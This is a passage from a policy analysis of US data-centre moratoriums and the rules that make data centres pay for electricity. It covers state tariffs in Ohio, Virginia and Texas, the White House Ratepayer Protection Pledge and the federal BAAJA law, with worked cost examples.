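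Those who agree that data centres should pay disagree about how binding the rules should be. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have required states only to consider charging large customers the full cost of the power plants and lines built for them, so a state regulator could have said no. Google, Microsoft and the industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, all supported it but maintained that data centres are not responsible for rising prices. A weak rule costs them little and helps them argue that stronger measures are unnecessary. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's top Democrat, called the pending bills "not nearly enough" and asked for a national moratorium instead. Kathy Castor of Florida, the Democrat who co-sponsored the cost bill, replied that halting all development was not practical.

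A similar disagreement later stopped a House-passed cost bill in the Senate. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked it because he thought it was too weak and offered his own bill, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026).

### Why party is a poor guide

Trump criticised New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, for pausing large data centres in July 2026. Less than three weeks later, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, also ordered a pause. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes his later freeze on environmental permits as the latest of several escalating steps before the November election. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has also called for limits, and lawmakers in Georgia and South Carolina have proposed freezes (Ryan, 2026, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes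 Statewide Data Center Moratorium*).

Growing opposition among voters has given politicians of both parties a reason to act. In polling by Heatmap, an energy news and research company, the share of Americans who would oppose a data centre near their home rose from 42% to 71% in a year.

Some Democrats strongly support particular data centres. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed her state's moratorium over a single project in a mill town. Where people live and what they stand to gain often explain their position better than party does. Texas Republicans usually advertise limited regulation to business, but Jim Holcomb, a county commissioner in Hill County, complained that developers had "found a sweet spot in a state that has limited regulations" (Insurance Journal, *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke*, 2026).

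Unions have reasons both to support a national halt and to oppose it. Most of the jobs a data centre brings are in construction, so building workers would lose work as soon as a halt began. In return, Sanders's bill would require any data centre built after the halt to pay prevailing wages and use project labor agreements, which set the terms of work with unions before a job begins. But those jobs would exist only if Congress ended the halt. Workers outside construction may worry more about losing their jobs to AI, which is why the bill also has a condition on job displacement.

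### Who backed the permitting law

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up federal permits and sets rules on data centres' grid costs, divided usual allies. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November, with 15 Democrats in favour, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. Hawley and Mike Rounds of South Dakota were the only Republicans to vote against it, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour and most Democrats against, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026).

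The American Clean Power Association, which represents wind, solar and battery companies, backed the law. So did union groups, power suppliers and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. The American Petroleum Institute supported it too, as its opponents pointed out on the campaign site No Dirty Data Center Deal. The Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and Earthjustice Action opposed it. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, voted no because she thought its changes to historic-preservation law ignored the objections of Native American tribes.

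Renewable-energy companies and environmental groups both want more clean power, but they disagreed about what faster permitting would produce. Wind and solar farms depend on long transmission lines, which are hard to get approved. The law makes it harder for a president to cancel a permit already granted, a protection clean-energy firms could reasonably value under Trump. Environmental groups expected the faster process to approve gas pipelines and gas plants too, since Trump's appointees would run the agencies for two more years and opponents would have fewer chances to sue. Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, called the bill "a massive giveaway to the data center industry".

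Opponents chose that emphasis deliberately, planning within hours of the bill's release to tie it to data centres, according to a leaked transcript cited in Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). Supporters answered that the bill would make data centres pay, and some claimed that it would not help the industry. Heatmap News rejected both that claim and the opposite one, that the bill was an unqualified gift. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill* (2026) reported that the law could speed up data centres and make them harder for residents to fight. Lee, who is from Utah and was one of the law's four main sponsors, had said in June that data-centre legislation was not among his priorities.

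Both sides therefore positioned themselves against data centres. Members of Congress who wanted permitting reform for other reasons had to show that they were making the industry pay, and those who disliked the reform could link it to an unpopular industry.

### What a pause can achieve

The best argument for a moratorium is that data centres are hard to undo. A transmission line may last 40 years, and new rules often exempt projects that already have permits, so projects approved this year may escape the better rules a town or state expects to write next year. Melanie Sachs, the Democrat who sponsored Maine's moratorium, told the state House that it was "not about being anti-development" but "about being pro-accountability". She said she wanted to avoid what had happened in states where the industry outpaced policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation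 Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

A pause can also strengthen a community's bargaining position, because delay is expensive for developers. Saline Township's settlement brought it $14 million from a $16 billion project. If the finished campus earned 10% a year, or $1.6 billion, the payment would equal a little over three days' earnings. A year's delay would cost the developer much less than $1.6 billion, since it would postpone the earnings and let the company use its money elsewhere in the meantime. But even if the delay cost only a tenth of that, $160 million, it would be more than 11 times what the township received, so a board that could lawfully delay the project could have asked for more.

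A county gains no leverage by threatening a delay that a court would strike down, and it may end up owing damages. Hill County adopted Texas's first county moratorium on data centres in May 2026 and rescinded it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million (The Texas Tribune (2026)). Hood County's commissioners had rejected a pause in February after a Republican state senator, Paul Bettencourt, warned that they had no authority to adopt one.

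A pause also helps a government only if it has the power to write the rule it needs. A town can use a year to draft noise limits and set minimum distances from homes, but not to change electricity rates, which the state controls. The pause at AEP Ohio, which AI Now Institute lists as a model, was better matched to the rule needed. The utility stopped connecting new data centres to its grid until July 2025, the month Ohio's regulator approved special terms for those customers.

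### Maine, New York and Texas

| Measure | What it stops | When it ends | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, LD 307 | New data centres of 20 MW or more | 1 November 2027 | Vetoed in April 2026 |
| New York, legislature's bill | Certain permits for large data centres | After one year | Passed in June 2026, not yet signed in early December |
| New York, Executive Order 62 | State environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more | When an impact study is finished, in about a year | Began on 14 July 2026 |
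| Texas, governor's directives | Grid approvals, then environmental permits | For grid approvals, when an audit is finished | Began on 3 August 2026 |

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on data centres. Governor Mills vetoed it on 24 April and said she would have signed it with an exemption for a $550 million data centre at a former paper mill in Jay. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base, and the developers promised 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones (Maine Governor's Office, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). Five days later the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds it needed (Budion 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*).

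Mills said the town had worked on the project for two years. But Sachs said town officials learned of the data centre only after she introduced her bill, that some of the permits were for an earlier project, and that her committee had asked for proof that the data centre would use little water and energy and received none. A blanket pause can block a project that a town wants, and if Mills was right, the bill would have done so on a site that already had industrial buildings and power lines. If Sachs was right, nobody had yet checked the claims that would have justified the exemption, and the purpose of the pause was to check them.

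Mills kept parts of the bill. She created a 15-member council by executive order to recommend policy on large data centres, and she signed a separate law that bars them from the state's business tax incentives.

New York's legislature passed a one-year data centre moratorium on 4 June by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Hochul did not sign it at the time. Her July order pauses only the state environmental agency's work on applications that were incomplete on 14 July. It exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Projects that need only local approval can continue, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out.

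During the pause, the order requires state agencies to study the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and noise, consider a fund through which developers would pay for grid improvements, and advise towns on what benefits to ask for (Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026)). Many local moratoriums cannot assign work on this scale. Hochul also wants to repeal the state's sales-tax exemptions. The developer of a proposed $19 billion data centre in the western New York town of Alabama has asked for $1.43 billion in exemptions, half from the state and half from local government, according to Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026).

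On 2 December, New York lawmakers rallied to say that Hochul's pause does not go far enough, and a bill with strict rules for data centres, apparently the one from June, was on its way to her desk (Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

Governor Abbott's first directive in Texas requires regulators to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection before they approve any more. Projects that break the rules "will be denied connection to the Texas grid" (Texas Governor's Office, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The law firm Jones Day says this falls short of a ban (*Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban*, 2026). About 300 large projects could face delays, while many others fall outside the audit (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*,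 2026). The audit could also help developers who pass it by removing speculative requests ahead of them in the queue.

### Projects can move next door

A local moratorium may send a data centre to the next county. Tract withdrew its Arizona project in 2024, and three months later it announced a similar one nearby. Where the grid is shared, the county that refused can end up worse off. If a Maryland county turns away a data centre and it opens in Virginia, the county's households still pay the higher PJM capacity price, while Virginia collects the property tax. Each county then has a reason to accept the project before its neighbour does, even if all of them would prefer that none did.

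AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls for a national pause with an end date, during which states and utility commissions would write their own rules. It also calls for a guarantee that federal law will not override stricter local laws. It describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affects people who "breathe the same air". AI Now calls this a collective action problem that the federal government can address effectively, though it also recommends statewide and regional pauses.

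AI Now's diagnosis is sound for costs that cross borders, but there is little evidence that moratoriums cause many moves. Most new data centres are going outside the metropolitan areas where most bans are, but developers may prefer those places for their cheap land and available power. A federal rule requiring every state to charge data centres the full cost of serving them would also stop developers from shopping around, because they could not avoid that cost by moving to another state. AI Now's argument therefore supports a national minimum standard as strongly as it supports a national halt. It favours the halt only if Congress would otherwise fail to pass the standard, or pass one with no force.

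Gae considers the same movement an advantage. He would leave pauses to local governments, because companies could then build "in areas that want them". That works for noise and land use, whose effects stay close to the site, but not for capacity prices and fine particles, which affect people elsewhere who had no vote.

### Pauses run out

Local governments adopted most of their moratoriums between June and August 2026. The six-month ones start to expire in December 2026, and the one-year ones expire between June and August 2027. New York's study should finish around then too, and Oregon's freeze on permits ends in July 2027. Hundreds of councils and several state agencies will therefore need finished rules within the same few months, and many of the councils will be hiring from the same small pool of planners and lawyers.

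A developer that knows when a pause will end can buy land, order equipment and prepare its application while it waits. The community's leverage shrinks as that date approaches, unless the council has used the time to write rules for data centres. Some local governments have already extended their pauses, but repeated extensions make a temporary halt look like a ban, which is easier to challenge in court.

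Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez avoid this problem by setting no end date. Their halt would last until Congress passed the laws they want. Companies that dislike regulation now benefit when Congress does nothing, but under the moratorium they would lose money every month it failed to act, so they would have a strong reason to lobby for rules. However, members of Congress who wanted no data centres at all could also block them indefinitely by voting against every law that could end the halt. The conditions for ending it are demanding, and include a requirement that data centres not worsen climate change, so a temporary moratorium could easily become permanent.

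### AI development could go abroad

Billy Bob Faulkingham, a Republican in Maine's House, told his colleagues that "our enemies are not going to stop putting data centers in their countries". Gae expects a national pause to send investment to the Nordic countries and India, which already attract data centres. Neither estimates how much investment would leave. Local pauses cannot have driven much of it abroad, since by October they were delaying only 2.3 GW of the projects in SemiAnalysis's forecast. The objection that data centres would go abroad applies mainly to a national halt, which would leave companies nowhere in the country to build.

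How much it matters if a moratorium pushes data centres abroad depends on why someone wants the moratorium. If a data centre moves from Virginia to Norway, households in Maryland no longer compete with it for power, and its neighbours no longer hear its fans. The moratorium has worked for them, although the jobs and taxes have gone too. Someone who fears AI itself has gained very little, because a model trained in Norway can do the same things as one trained in Virginia.

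The moratorium bill deals with this by banning exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have laws requiring both government approval of AI products and a public share in the industry's wealth, so the ban would cover nearly the whole world, including allies. It would slow companies that rely on American chips, but China could still build with its own, and other countries would have a reason to develop alternatives.

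Sanders's office points out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both spoken in favour of slowing down. Both said this would depend on other countries slowing down too. The export ban would be an attempt to impose that condition on other governments without negotiating it with them.

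## Do state tariffs and company pledges make data centres pay?

People who would accept data centres as long as they pay can already point to company promises to cover their own costs and to special electricity tariffs that state regulators have approved for very large customers. Nobody can enforce the promises, but the tariffs are binding. After one took effect in central Ohio, the queue of data centres asking for power shrank by about four-fifths. However, the tariffs mainly ensure that a data centre pays its utility bill. They do less to ensure that the bill is large enough, and it leaves out some of the costs households complain about.

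### The White House pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on 4 March 2026, eight days after President Trump announced it in his State of the Union address. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists five commitments. The companies will:

- build, bring or buy enough new power supply to meet their new demand, and pay its full cost
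- pay for all the grid upgrades their data centres need
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power
- hire locally and invest in training
- work with grid operators and, whenever possible, offer their backup generators during shortages

The pledge has no deadlines, reporting requirements or penalties, and nobody is responsible for judging whether a company has kept it. Companies "voluntarily negotiate" their rates, so one that fails to agree with its utility has not clearly broken the pledge. If a data centre opens in 2027 and the power plant meant to supply it opens in 2031, other customers could pay higher prices for four years while the company still claims to be keeping the pledge.

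Trump issued a proclamation the same day declaring the commitments national policy, according to EPA (2026). The proclamation does not by itself let a household sue a company whose data centre has raised the household's bill. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said the signers were making themselves accountable to the president and the American people (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026).

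In July Trump widened the pledge to include the other parties that influence prices. Boak and Daly (2026) reported in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had signed by then. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* site now lists more than 300 organisations, most of them electric cooperatives and utilities. Anthropic is not among them. The White House presents the longer list as its answer to critics who doubted that anyone could enforce the pledge, since regulators, buyers and sellers of power together set prices.

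But the pledge does not bind a state's utility commission, which decides rates in formal cases, even if the governor signs it, and it does not change the rates a signing utility already charges. When Duke Energy joined in July, North Carolina's governor and attorney general, Josh Stein and Jeff Jackson, asked it to turn the promise into enforceable protections for customers in their state (McLaughlin (2026), in *NC leaders push Duke Energy*). State law can also stop a willing company from keeping its promise. The R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier* argues that more states should let business customers choose their own electricity supplier, which would make it easier for companies to bring their own power.

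Many in the energy industry thought the pledge added little. One expert said in Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug* that many utilities already had price schedules with the same features. That is a fair criticism of its content, but the pledge has had some political use. When Ohio's regulator imposed a new binding rule on data centres in August, its chair said the rule built partly on the pledge. Companies that have publicly agreed to pay will find it harder to tell a state commission that paying is unreasonable.

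### What the companies have done

Signers do not have to report anything, so the best evidence on their conduct comes from utility cases, where they have to say what terms they will accept. The evidence on Microsoft is mixed. In January 2026 it promised in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* to pay enough that its data centres would not raise local electricity prices. In Wisconsin it supported a tariff under which it would carry the long-term risk of any power plant built to serve it, according to Microsoft (2026). In May it proposed its own tariff in Nevada, intended to keep data centres' infrastructure costs off household and small-business bills, according to Developments Today's *Microsoft's Ratepayer Protection Tariff*.

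Yet Microsoft argued in Illinois that the state should not require it to sign binding commitments to pay for the costs it causes, according to Jacobs (2026), *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*. Jacobs works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which takes part in many of these cases. He does not date the argument, so Microsoft may have made it before signing the pledge.

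In October 2024 Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta backed a rival to the tariff that Ohio later approved (Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*). News From The States reported that their version had lower minimum payments, a more gradual start and easier exits. All four signed the pledge 17 months later. They may have changed their minds, or they may prefer promises whose terms they can negotiate themselves.

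Jacobs also complains about what households can find out and what they pay. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building ten gas plants for Meta's data centre and says the benefits to other customers will eventually outweigh their costs. When the Union of Concerned Scientists and its allies asked for information on the site's power demand and permanent jobs, Entergy and Meta refused and fought a subpoena. Jacobs also found that utilities in eight states committed $3.1 billion in 2025 to grid upgrades that connect data centres, knowing that all their customers would pay. The upgrades predate the pledge, but its signers have now promised to cover this kind of cost, so the 2026 total will be a useful test of the pledge.

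xAI made the most specific promise at the signing. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, said xAI would develop 1.2 GW of power as the main supply for its supercomputer, and would do the same for every additional data centre. Its temporary gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, certainly count as bringing its own power. A company can therefore protect ratepayers, as the pledge asks, and still pollute its neighbours' air, which the pledge does not mention. The commitment on backup generators could even make the air worse, because most of them burn diesel and grids often run short on hot afternoons, when smog also tends to be bad.

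Some companies have given money directly. In August 2026 American Electric Power (AEP), whose subsidiary AEP Ohio serves the Columbus area, announced $8.4 million of bill relief paid for by five data centre companies. According to Shillcock (2026), *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*, it would help about 21,000 people, or roughly $400 each. The companies chose the amount, and it does not rise with the power they use.

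### How a large-load tariff works

A tariff is a utility's published schedule of prices and terms, which a state commission approves and can enforce. A large-load tariff applies to customers big enough to need their own grid planning. It usually has six parts.

The commission first puts these customers in a separate class so that it can calculate the cost of serving them and charge them accordingly. Otherwise, a data centre shares a rate with factories and other large businesses, and either those businesses or households cover any shortfall.

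The minimum payment matters most if a customer uses less power than it asked for. Utilities normally bill large customers for the energy they use and for their highest demand in the month. The demand charge helps pay for equipment that the utility must keep ready. Suppose a data centre contracts for 500 MW at a demand charge of $10 per kilowatt per month, but its demand peaks at only 200 MW. Without a minimum, it owes $2 million a month in demand charges. With an 85% minimum, it pays for 425 MW, or $4.25 million. The difference is $27 million a year, which other customers might otherwise have to cover.

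An 85% minimum would also affect successful projects. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centres typically use only about half of their grid connection, so a company that contracted for its whole connection would often pay for power it never drew. It would therefore have good reason to ask for less capacity.

A minimum payment of $4.25 million a month guarantees the utility $612 million over a 12-year contract. If the customer could leave freely after five years, the utility would lose the remaining $357 million, so tariffs add an exit fee. A fee equal to three years of minimum payments would recover $153 million of that. The utility would recover the rest only if another customer took over the capacity.

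Collateral protects the utility if the customer cannot pay. It can be cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from a parent company. It matters because developers often set up a separate company for each project, and that company may own little besides the project.

Finally, the customer may have to pay for grid upgrades, but if a one-time payment replaces the usual transmission charge, other customers can end up worse off.

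| | AEP Ohio | Virginia | DTE's contracts for Saline Township |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | New data centres above 25 MW | Customers of 25 MW or more | One project of 1,383 MW |
| Minimum payment | 85% of contracted demand | 85% for wires, 60% for generation | 80% of contracted demand |
| Contract length | Up to 12 years | At least 14 years | At least 19 years |

Most of these parts guard against stranded costs but do not ensure that the price covers the cost of service. If the 500 MW customer pays $10 per kilowatt each month but costs the utility $14, other customers lose $2 million a month, even when it uses everything it contracted for and never misses a payment. ComEd, the Chicago utility, proposed security deposits for data centres. Jacobs calls these a half-measure because they protect the utility from unpaid bills while the costs of serving data centres still go into everyone's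 rates.

### What happened in Ohio

AEP Ohio has tested a tariff for longer than most utilities. When the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved it in July 2025, ending the utility's pause on new connections, the queue to connect stood at 30,000 MW. The combined peak demand of all AEP Ohio's customers has been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years. The commission's chair, Jenifer French, said the tariff protects other customers while letting data centres "continue to thrive within Ohio" (PUCO (2025)).

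Developers in AEP Ohio's queue had 45 days to request and pay for an engineering study, for which the law firm Vorys put the fee at $10,000 to $100,000. Anyone who missed a deadline went to the back of the queue. Developers of projects totalling about 13,000 MW paid. After AEP Ohio showed them what the service would cost and what they would have to guarantee, developers signed contracts for 5,642 MW, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

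| Stage | Demand | Left since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the queue | 30,000 MW | |
| Developer paid for a study | about 13,000 MW | about 17,000 MW |
| Developer signed a contract | 5,642 MW | about 7,400 MW |

AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, which is a good explanation for most of the fall. A $100,000 fee is trivial to anyone about to spend billions, so the developers who would not pay it probably had no customer or had asked for power in several places. Some may have been put off by the terms that would follow, which they already knew.

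AEP Ohio's figures do not show what happened to the other 7,400 MW. Those developers paid for a study, then refused to sign when they saw the price. Some may have had no tenant willing to commit for so long. Others may have gone to another utility or decided to generate their own power, in which case the tariff moved the costs elsewhere. The tariff did not drive all data centres out of Ohio, though, since some companies signed.

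The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members fear their own industries could be singled out next, disputes the achievement. Its president, Ryan Augsburger, says the 30,000 MW was a claim AEP made to the media, not the forecast it used for planning, and that AEP has not lowered the forecast it gives PJM. If that forecast stays the same, a shorter queue does not lower anyone's capacity costs.

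AEP's own account partly supports him. AEP (2025) told PJM that contracts that require customers to pay whether or not they use the power backed 77% of the projects in its forecast through 2030, and less binding letters of agreement backed the other 23%. If the forecast rested on signed agreements, most of the speculative queue was probably never in it, which would also make the forecast sounder than the association suggests.

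The commission also approved the tariff after AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 MW of data centres, which is 68% of the nearly 18,000 MW that the company expects to connect by 2035. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page lists customers with existing contracts as exempt. The company warned that its next rate case could change the exemption, but the minimum monthly charge that the commission added in that case, in April 2026, was for new data centre customers (WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026)). For the older contracts, households depend on whatever protections AEP Ohio negotiated at the time.

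Ohio households have not seen their bills fall. The April decision could add up to $4.38 a month to the average household's bill by the end of 2026, rising to $10.28 by 2028, if AEP Ohio spends the full amount the commission allowed, according to the Ohio Environmental Council's *Statement on PUCO’s Approval of AEP Ohio’s Distribution Rate Increase* (2026). The increase pays for local distribution, which data centres hardly affect, so it is not evidence for or against the tariff. But it does show why residents might see little benefit from a tariff that works, since at best the tariff prevents an increase they would never have known about.

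The manufacturers also argue that the minimum payments enrich AEP. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) quotes AEP telling investors that contractual minimums were helping to raise its revenue. The association's expert witness had testified that the tariff could cost customers billions. Minimum payments should raise revenue, and this helps other customers if the commission uses the money to hold down their rates. Between rate cases, however, a utility can generally keep much of any extra income.

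The association has asked the Ohio Supreme Court to overturn the tariff. The state's consumer advocate filed a brief defending it in March 2026, according to the Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

Ohioans can choose their power supplier, and those who do not choose get a default price that the utility sets through auctions. A data centre could leave its supplier when market prices rose and return to the default price, and households would then share the cost of buying extra power for it. Since August 2026 the commission has also required data centres to give 180 days' notice before returning. AEP Ohio must buy their power separately and charge them the entire cost (PUCO (2026)).

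### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's regulator approved its own version for Dominion Energy's largest customers in November 2025. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that contracts last at least 14 years and that customers put up millions of dollars of collateral for each megawatt. The Brookings Institution, which published the article, receives unrestricted donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The terms take effect in January 2027, so there are no results yet.

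The minimum charge is lower for power plants than for wires, at 60% of contracted power against 85%. Dominion owns plants, unlike AEP Ohio, so the lower minimum could involve a great deal of money. A customer that used 40% of its contracted power would pay for 60% of the generation set aside for it, and Dominion would have to sell the unpaid 40% or recover its cost from other customers. The risk is lower while power is scarce, because somebody will want the spare supply, but it would be much higher if AI companies cut back together. Travis Kavulla, a former chairman of Montana's utility commission, has suggested that Virginia may need to adjust the rates further so that data centres pay their full cost.

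Texas's Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, sets rules as well as fees for customers of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they are seeking power elsewhere in the state. Those that connect after 2025 must also accept being cut off when a shortage forces blackouts. Before a shortage gets that bad, the grid operator can tell sites with backup generators to run them or use less power.

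If Texas were short by 1,000 MW, cutting off one very large data centre could keep the power on in several hundred thousand homes. The data centre would usually lose little operating time, since 20 hours of emergencies a year is about 0.2% of the time. But a rule that applies only in emergencies does little about ordinary bills. To reduce how many plants and lines a region needs, data centres would also have to cut their demand at the normal yearly peaks. Google and Indiana Michigan Power, another AEP company, filed a contract in 2025 under which Google would reduce its demand when the grid needed it to (EPRI).

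Texas makes large customers pay the upfront cost of their connection, but lawmakers rejected a requirement for separate tariffs, as Klaus and MacCarthy point out. Yet about a year after the law passed, the state's queue exceeded 410 GW and Governor Abbott ordered his audit. The comparison with Ohio suggests that minimum payments and collateral clear a queue more effectively than study fees and disclosure. The comparison is imperfect, because the Texas law left much of the detail for the state's utility commission to set in rules, and Texas has attracted far more speculation.

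### What tariffs leave out

The largest cost that AEP Ohio's tariff leaves unaddressed is the price of capacity in PJM. A 500 MW data centre in Ohio pays about $59 million a year for its own capacity at the latest auction price, but nothing for helping to raise the price that everyone else pays. Ohio's commission can influence how its utilities divide the capacity bill, but FERC oversees the price. If Ohio put the whole increase on its own data centres, they would also pay for the part caused by data centres in Virginia.

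Secrecy makes the tariffs hard to check. Developers typically negotiate their sites and power supply under non-disclosure agreements and announce a project when the decisions are effectively final, according to the Uptime Institute's *Microsoft’s Community-First Plan needs more work* (2026). A tariff helps because its terms are public and the same for everyone. Special contracts can be stricter than a tariff, but Michigan approved the ones for Saline Township without a contested case, in which outsiders could have tested the price.

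States also compete for the investment. Drew Marsh, Entergy's chief executive, praised the pledge in March and said his company had worked with state leaders "to recruit a new industry with attractive power agreements". He said the agreements also protect existing customers, which may be true. But a state commission that asks for more than its neighbours risks losing the project, and utilities earn a return on what they build, so neither has much reason to demand the strictest terms. Georgia's legislature considered a bill this year to bar utilities from passing data centres' costs to other customers, but did not pass it. California has ordered a study of cost shifts but has not enacted protections. Ohio and Virginia may have been able to go further because they already had large clusters of data centres that companies wanted to join. A state trying to attract its first data centre has less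 leverage.

Tariffs also give companies a reason to avoid the grid. On-site gas turbines require no minimum payment to a utility. If strict terms push a data centre towards them, ratepayers may avoid higher bills while its neighbours breathe the exhaust. No electricity tariff charges for exhaust fumes, fan noise or a town's water, so a data centre can pay its utility in full without compensating its neighbours for any of these.

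Pennsylvania is trying to deal with several of these costs at once. In June 2026 Governor Josh Shapiro announced standards under which developers would bear the full cost of new power plants built for them and meet environmental requirements. He wants the legislature to make meeting these standards a condition of the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres. Klaus and MacCarthy report that the exemption could cost more than $517 million a year by 2030–31. It would give companies a strong reason to comply, but taxpayers would bear the cost of that incentive.

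## Can federal law and federal agencies make data centres pay?

A state that asks more of data centres than its neighbours do may lose them, and no single state can change a capacity price that thirteen states share. Federal rules could deal with both problems. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which became law on 3 December 2026, makes utilities charge data centres more for using high-voltage lines and pass the extra money on to other customers. One of the law's sponsors quotes an estimate of about $3.5 billion a year, or only about $10 a year for an average home. The law does little about the price of capacity, which has cost households in PJM far more. The federal government has also recently been loosening its rules on data centres' air pollution.

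### What the law requires

Most of BAAJA's nearly 500 pages are about permits. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) summarises the main terms for data centres. Under the law, AI data centres, software-service facilities and cryptocurrency mines must pay all the transmission costs assigned to them. Before a utility builds or upgrades equipment for one of these facilities, it must get a financial guarantee or other funding from the operator. An operator that ends its contract or stops buying power may still owe its assigned costs. Utilities cannot charge households or other customers additional retail costs tied to these facilities.

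The guarantee and the lasting liability deal with stranded costs. Suppose a utility builds a $400 million line for a data centre and recovers the cost evenly over 40 years. If the operator leaves after eight years, $320 million is still outstanding. A state tariff with an exit fee of three years' payments would recover about $30 million of that. Under BAAJA, the operator could remain liable for the full $320 million. But if the project's company owns little else, the utility could recover only the amount guaranteed. With a guarantee of $100 million, other customers would have to cover the remaining $220 million.

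The larger change is in how utilities price transmission. FERC has generally let a utility charge a new customer either for the upgrades it needs or for an ordinary share of the whole grid, but not both. BAAJA requires utilities to charge data centres more than they do now and to use the extra money to cut other customers' transmission charges, according to *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consultancy Grid Strategies. The climate group Evergreen Action supported the law, arguing that data centres would pay "their full share, and then some" (*BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill*, 2026).

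For example, a hypothetical utility serves 10,000 MW of peak demand and spends $500 million a year on transmission. A new 500 MW data centre requires upgrades that cost another $40 million a year.

| How the data centre pays | Data centre pays | Everyone else pays | Change for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it arrives | | $500.0 million | |
| Ordinary charge, with upgrades spread over all customers | $25.7 million | $514.3 million | $14.3 million more |
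| Upgrades only | $40.0 million | $500.0 million | none |
| Upgrades, plus an ordinary share of the older grid | $63.8 million | $476.2 million | $23.8 million less |

Evergreen Action's description fits the last row. Charging for both would also prevent the problem that Concentric Energy Advisors identified, in which a data centre pays for its own upgrades and then avoids an ordinary charge that rises every year.

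FERC has 90 days, until 3 March 2027, to propose rules on how to share these costs. It would then take public comments and issue a final rule, and each utility would file revised prices. FERC took 13 months to go from proposal to final rule when it last overhauled how power plants connect to the grid, and 25 months for its most recent rule on regional transmission planning. At those speeds, the final rule would arrive between April 2028 and April 2029, after the data centres due in 2027 have opened.

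A late rule could still apply to those sites. Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the law's four main sponsors, told ABC News that it applies to "current and future data centers". If FERC's rules follow that reading, BAAJA will cover customers that AEP Ohio's tariff exempted because they had already signed contracts. Companies that signed long contracts on the old terms will have good reason to challenge that reading in court.

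### What binds, and what a state can decline

| Provision | Who has to act | Can a state decline it? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher transmission charges for data centres | Utilities, under FERC's rules | No |
| Guarantees before construction | Utilities and operators | No |
| Liability after a contract ends | Operators | No |
| No extra retail costs for other customers | Utilities and state commissions | No, but state commissions set retail rates |
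| Separate reports on electricity sold to data centres | Utilities | No |
| Ratepayer Protection Floor | State commissions | Yes |
| Technical help for communities weighing a project | Federal government | Communities need not use it |

The Ratepayer Protection Floor is a set of further protections that Goggin and colleagues say states "could" adopt. Evergreen Action calls them minimum safeguards that go beyond what many states now do. But they won't protect households in states that decline to adopt them, and the states most eager to attract data centres are the most likely to decline.

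Congress had legal reasons to leave this part optional. In 1982 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make state utility commissions consider federal standards. Ten years later it ruled that Congress cannot order states to carry out a federal programme. Congress could set retail electricity prices itself, but since 1935 it has left them to the states, and FERC has no power to set them.

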